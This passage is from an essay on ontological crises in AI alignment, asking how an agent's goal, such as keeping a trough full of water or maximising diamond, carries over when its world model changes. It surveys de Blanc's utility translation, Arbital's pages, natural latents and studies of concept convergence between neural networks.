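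Researchers have discussed this problem mostly for artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that choose actions to reach a goal. Such an agent has a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it behaves. Its designers state its goal using a concept from that model, the goal concept. If the agent learns enough to replace the model, the new one may not include the goal concept. Human goals depend on concepts too. Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that what people value, and even what they are able to value, depends on the concepts they use, so a machine that ignores those concepts can systematically misjudge their values.

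Some writing on AI uses Kuhn's word "incommensurable" for a different problem. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, for example, two values are incommensurable when no single scale measures them both. That is a problem about weighing one goal against another, and it can arise even when everyone has the same concepts.

### A trough of water

Suppose a farmer in 1750 had built a machine with the goal "keep the trough full of water". Its world model is the chemistry of the day, in which water is an element that is liquid by nature and ice is a solid. The machine then replaces this model with modern chemistry. What happens to its goal depends on how its word "water" got its reference.

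If the farmer pointed at a stream and meant whatever substance was in it, the word refers to H2O in both models. The machine can restate its goal as "keep the trough full of H2O" and carry on.

The word "water" may instead refer partly to each of two things, as Newton's "mass" does on Field's account. The old model held that water is a distinct substance and that it is always liquid. H2O in any state fits the first belief, and liquid H2O fits the second. The difference usually doesn't matter, but when the trough freezes, the sentence "the trough is full of water" becomes neither true nor false by Field's rule. A historian of chemistry can stop there, but the machine has to either heat the trough or leave it alone, and leaving it alone amounts to counting the ice as water. Ice is also a case where the old kind "solid" and the new kind "H2O" overlap, though neither contains the other.

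Finally, the farmer may have defined water as "the element that is liquid by nature". Nothing fits this description, so the trough can never count as full. Every action fails equally, so the machine has no reason to fetch anything.

| In the trough | "Water" means H2O in any state | "Water" means liquid H2O | "Water" means the element that is liquid by nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream water | full | full | not full |
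| Ice | full | not full | not full |
| Heavy water | full | full | not full |

In the 1930s chemists first isolated heavy water, whose hydrogen is an isotope about twice as heavy as the ordinary kind. It looks like ordinary water and chemists count it as a form of H2O, but mammals that drink nothing else die. The farmer, who wanted live cattle, would have ruled it out, yet both sensible readings of the goal allow it. The new isotopes fit inside the old kind "hydrogen", so no kinds cross. A discovery can therefore spoil a goal without producing incommensurability in Kuhn's sense.

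An agent may also drift towards cases where the readings of its goal disagree. Physicists looked for situations in which the two senses of "mass" coincide because they wanted a fair test, but the agent has no such motive. If it looks for the easiest way to reach its goal, then in winter the reading that counts ice as water leaves it with nothing to do.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named the problem and proposed a solution for very simple agents. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's world model. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell how good a given state is.

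He assumes that the goal is a utility function, which gives each state of the model a number, higher for better states. A model has a finite number of states, which the agent does not observe directly. Each action moves the world from one state to another with some probability, and each state produces each observation with some probability.

To translate the utility function, he looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. The agent then values a new state by averaging the old utilities:

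utility of new state s = sum over old states t of φ(t given s) × old utility of t

Many maps are possible, and he wants the one that makes the two models imitate each other best. For this he also needs a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states back to new ones. The test of a pair of maps goes as follows:

1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into old states with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
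3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

He runs the same test in the other direction, and compares the models' predictions about observations in a similar way. He calculates each mismatch using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total mismatch. His program searches for this pair by starting from random values and improving them in small steps.

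He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model has four squares in a row. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor really has five squares. The best map from ten runs was this:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
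| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the fifth square translates into the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. The agent therefore goes to the new right end, as we would want.

When a word's reference splits, the method can assign partial utility. Suppose the designers had instead told the agent to stand on the second square from the left. The same map gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the third about one half, because the old word "second" now fits both to some extent. One advantage over Field's rule is that the agent always gets a verdict. But the one half comes from the fit between the two models, not from what the designers wanted. A frozen trough might likewise count as half a trough of water only because of how the models fit.

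Even the best map is imperfect. If the agent steps right from the third of the five squares, it arrives on the fourth. By de Blanc's figures, the old model, predicting through the translation, assigns a probability of only 0.36 to the fourth square and 0.50 to the fifth. A goal about the right end still carries over, but a goal about the middle of the corridor might not.

Crossing kinds are less of a problem for de Blanc's method, because a kind in such a model is a set of states and φ translates states one at a time. The old and new kinds never have to fit into a single classification, just as nobody needed one to go through Ptolemy's list of planets body by body. The method does need both models to have the same possible actions and observations, and de Blanc assumes that they do. He calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

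His map also covers every new state, which may be too strong a requirement. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), one of the few papers on AI that mention Kuhn, describes incommensurability as a map that acts only partially between two subjects' state spaces. On this view, some new states would have no translation, and the old utility function would be undefined for them. These gaps would be the counterpart, for goals, of Wang's truth-value gaps. The paper cites Kuhn's 1962 book but does not discuss his later account of kinds.

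In his University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Rao Pärnpuu changed the corridor into a grid. The agent can still move only left and right, but it can see four rows of four squares. Pärnpuu says that if the top row has five squares and the agent is in the second row, it is not obvious what the agent will do. "The right end" used to mean one place. It can now mean the end of the agent's own row or the far column, which the agent can't reach. Only the designers know which of these they cared about, and comparing the two models won't reveal it.

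Pärnpuu sorts such problems by difficulty. In the easiest, a law connects the old concept with a new one, as heat is connected with the motion of molecules. In harder cases, one old kind, such as pain, corresponds to many different physical states. He puts incommensurability last, with "mass" as an example, because he thinks neither a connecting law nor more observation is enough, and the agent has to understand both theories. He takes the idea from Feyerabend and does not cite Kuhn. This matters because Feyerabend described a new theory that replaces the old one's whole ontology, whereas Kuhn's late version leaves most of the vocabulary in place for the agent to use.

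### Diamonds, heat and witches

In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) made the problem concrete with an imaginary program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so "carbon atom" is a basic item in the program's model. The program then discovers protons and neutrons. The common-sense response is to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and go on making diamonds. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky founded, calls this step "utility rebinding" and states that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's method, which covers only small finite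 models, presumably did not count.

The page also describes an agent that cannot rebind because it can only consider universes in which atoms are basic. Given evidence for nuclei and quantum physics, it would conclude that an enormous computer built of basic atoms was simulating the quantum world it observed, and it would try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Its goal concept is empty in the real world, like "the element that is liquid by nature". The trough machine stops acting, but this agent bases all its actions on the tiny chance that its old physics is right.

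Rebinding does not settle every case either. A carbon-14 atom has two more neutrons than an ordinary carbon atom, so it is heavier, but it forms the same bonds. Arbital compares asking whether it counts as carbon to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Even when physics and biology supply all the facts, people still have to decide how much they care about such cases. Like the deuterium in heavy water, carbon-14 is an isotope and does not cut across any older kind, so Kuhn's thesis does not cover the hardest part of Yudkowsky's own example.

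Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when something valuable turns out to consist of something else, humans and machines should by default value the second thing as they valued the first. For example, people who care about warmth and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on caring about warmth under its new description, rather than conclude that it never existed.

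The page treats two harder cases, which correspond closely to split and empty reference. In the first, people have lumped together the heat of a fire and the "heat" of a chilli pepper. No single thing corresponds to what they valued, so they must either value two things or reconsider whether they cared about both. In the second, people have come to believe that heat is a fluid, caloric, and that this fluid is what they value. When they learn that caloric does not exist, they can "rewind" to the good feeling about warmth that they had before they adopted the theory and carry that over, rather than having to look for the nearest fluid.

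Rewinding would give the right answer for every row of the trough table. The farmer wanted the cattle to drink, and cattle can't drink ice or live on heavy water. But the machine had only the sentence about the trough, not the farmer's purpose. Pärnpuu's example of a goal without an object has the same difficulty. Someone tells a machine to eradicate witches and measures its success by how much disease there is. The machine kills supposed witches and finds that disease does not decline. Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine what could justify a switch from witches to bacteria. The measure of disease could justify it, because it reflects why anyone wanted to be rid of witches. When a goal concept refers to nothing, some goals that use it are impossible and others are trivial. A machine with only the goal "as few witches as possible" would learn that its goal had been met before it started.

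Arbital concedes that consistency alone does not require an agent to rescue its goal. An agent that stops caring about warmth is as coherent as one that cares about moving particles. The argument is an appeal to people whose intuitions are still unsettled, and a program could not derive it from its own goal.

The default also fits substances and their parts better than it fits crossing kinds. Heat consists of moving particles, but Ptolemy's planets do not consist of Copernican ones, so there is no new kind to which their value can be transferred. The page's astronomical example is the Sun, which we should still care about after learning that it does not circle the Earth. The Sun is an individual in both theories, so a goal about it does not raise the sort of difficulty Kuhn described.

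### When a counterpart is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask under what conditions one agent can be sure that another has a counterpart for its concept. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with different latents. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of Bob's latent fixes the value of hers, whichever latent he uses.

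Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation.** Once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature satisfies both conditions, at least approximately. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Someone could work out the temperature from either chunk, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

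The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice is then guaranteed a translation if and only if her latent is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because any information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent. If Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, it is shared information, so Bob's latent must contain it. Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each part alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

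Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their work will carry over into future paradigms. They cite Quine but not Kuhn, and neither de Blanc nor the two Arbital pages on goals mention Kuhn. Applying these proposals to crossing kinds therefore goes beyond the claims in these sources.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural over the same two parts of the world, each determines the other. They therefore sort cases in the same way, so their kinds can't cross. Kinds can cross only if at least one latent is not natural or the two latents explain different observations. For example, the kinds "tree" and "conifer" can cross because they depend on different observations, height and seeds.

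Planets are a harder case. Let X₁ and X₂ be records of a light's position in the sky in two different years. An astronomer can tell from either record whether the light wanders among the stars, so any model that accounts for everything the two records have in common, including the Copernican one, must determine whether it wanders. The theorem therefore guarantees a counterpart for "wanders among the stars", the description that matched Ptolemy's list without a mistake, but not for the expectation that wanderers circle the Earth. A goal would survive if it depended on the list, but not if it depended on that expectation.

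The theorem's guarantee does not cover split reference. Newton's and Einstein's theories make nearly the same predictions at everyday speeds, where Newton's "mass" has two counterparts, rest mass and relativistic mass, that are almost equal. At high speeds, someone with a goal about mass would need to know which of the two to use, but the theorem no longer applies because the theories' predictions differ.

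The theorem also holds approximately, which makes it more useful but adds another difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

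Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, for which heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority. Carol regards every bias as equally likely, so she expects to meet such a coin only rarely. An agent that could pick the coin might always pick one of these. A translation that is good on average can therefore fail badly in rare cases, and an agent with goals can make those cases more common.

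A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common value and are independent once that value is fixed. Nobody knows how many of the concepts people use to state their goals come close to meeting these conditions.

### Do separately trained models form matching concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts converge in practice. Part of their evidence is a 2024 paper in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes come to represent the world in the same way. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other.

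Later experiments support a weaker claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores go up simply because networks get bigger. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those produced by chance when the inputs are shuffled. Most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of inputs then disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, even when one worked on images and another on text.

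*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On a common similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the networks' shared design. But untrained networks have not learned any concepts, so their high score is also a reason to distrust the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that results depend on the measure chosen, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) responds by arranging the possible criteria of similarity in a lattice and examining which of them a given pair of models satisfies.

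An agent that restates its goal has to treat "water" and "H2O" as the same thing, and associating both with "trough" is little help. A finding about synonyms is therefore closer to what a goal needs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models. Concepts that are merely related clustered together in three of them, but synonyms in different words did so in only one, Mistral. The paper suggests that, for most of these models, the agreement reflects which words occur together in the training texts, though it leaves the question open.

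Other researchers look for individual concepts. They train a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, hoping that each one matches a concept a person could name. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models, after converting their internal states into a common format, and recorded the 32 most active features for each input. About 24 of the 32 matched between any two models. Depending on the pair, 59.1 to 61.4 per cent of the features active in either model were active in both. The range was 60.2 to 61.3 per cent for pairs that included a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. One of the shared features responds to number words and another to nationalities. This is good evidence that people can build a translation between models, but weaker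 evidence that the models formed the same concepts by themselves, since the common format was designed to bring them together.

The tool is also unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same data from the same model, Llama 3 8B, with different random starting points, and only 30 per cent of their features matched. So a difference between two dictionaries need not mean that the models differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different data and found that 25 to 57 per cent of their features matched one to one, against at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older statistical method. The overlap is therefore much greater than an arbitrary way of dividing the data would give.

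Even a perfect score on these tests would leave the trough machine's problem unsolved. The tests measure agreement on samples of existing data, where ice and heavy water are rare and nobody is trying to find cases where two concepts differ.

### Is paraphrase enough?

Many readers will think the problem is exaggerated, because people often change their theories and keep their goals. For example, people still wanted to swim in water after chemists found that it is a compound. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that concepts split, merge and change their names, but points out that in some everyday cases a one-line dictionary entry is enough to align two people's concepts. When no single word matches a concept, a phrase or a list often does, as with Ptolemy's planets.

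The strongest version of this view is in a comment beneath Arbital's page. The commenter argues that nobody would build a capable agent by writing "carbon atom" into its model by hand. The agent would learn from experience what the word refers to, and its beliefs about the referent would change automatically along with its beliefs about physics. On this view, which applies Sankey's position to goals, the crisis is an artefact of the diamond example.

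The reply works whenever the old word has one referent in the new model. It helps less when there are two candidates, because the agent can know everything about both without knowing which one its designers meant. Sterelny's visitor to Mars had the same trouble when he pointed at the schmat, and could solve it by adding a description. The farmer could likewise tell the machine that ice doesn't count.

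So an agent might treat its goal as uncertain and ask. Arbital recommends this too, but notes that the agent would then have to find its programmers in its new model, where the same problem could arise again. Asking also assumes that someone notices the doubtful case in time. In *implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant asks whether a machine could instead learn to extend a concept by itself from a limited set of human answers to factual questions. If extending the concept correctly depends on our values, he asks, where would the machine have got them? Another participant answers that it got them from the assumption that the concept has a true boundary. For the trough, this would mean there was a fact in 1750 about whether heavy water counts as water for the farmer's purposes. Perhaps there was, since heavy water would have killed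 the cattle, but that was a fact about cattle and not about how anyone used the word.

The defenders of paraphrase are right that crossing kinds alone do not prevent anyone from keeping a goal. The farmer would have had to decide about heavy water even though no kinds crossed. But crossing does affect how soon the decision must be made. The farmer's successors could have put off deciding about heavy water until the 1930s, but ice was in the trough every winter, so the machine would have had to decide about ice as soon as it learned the new chemistry.
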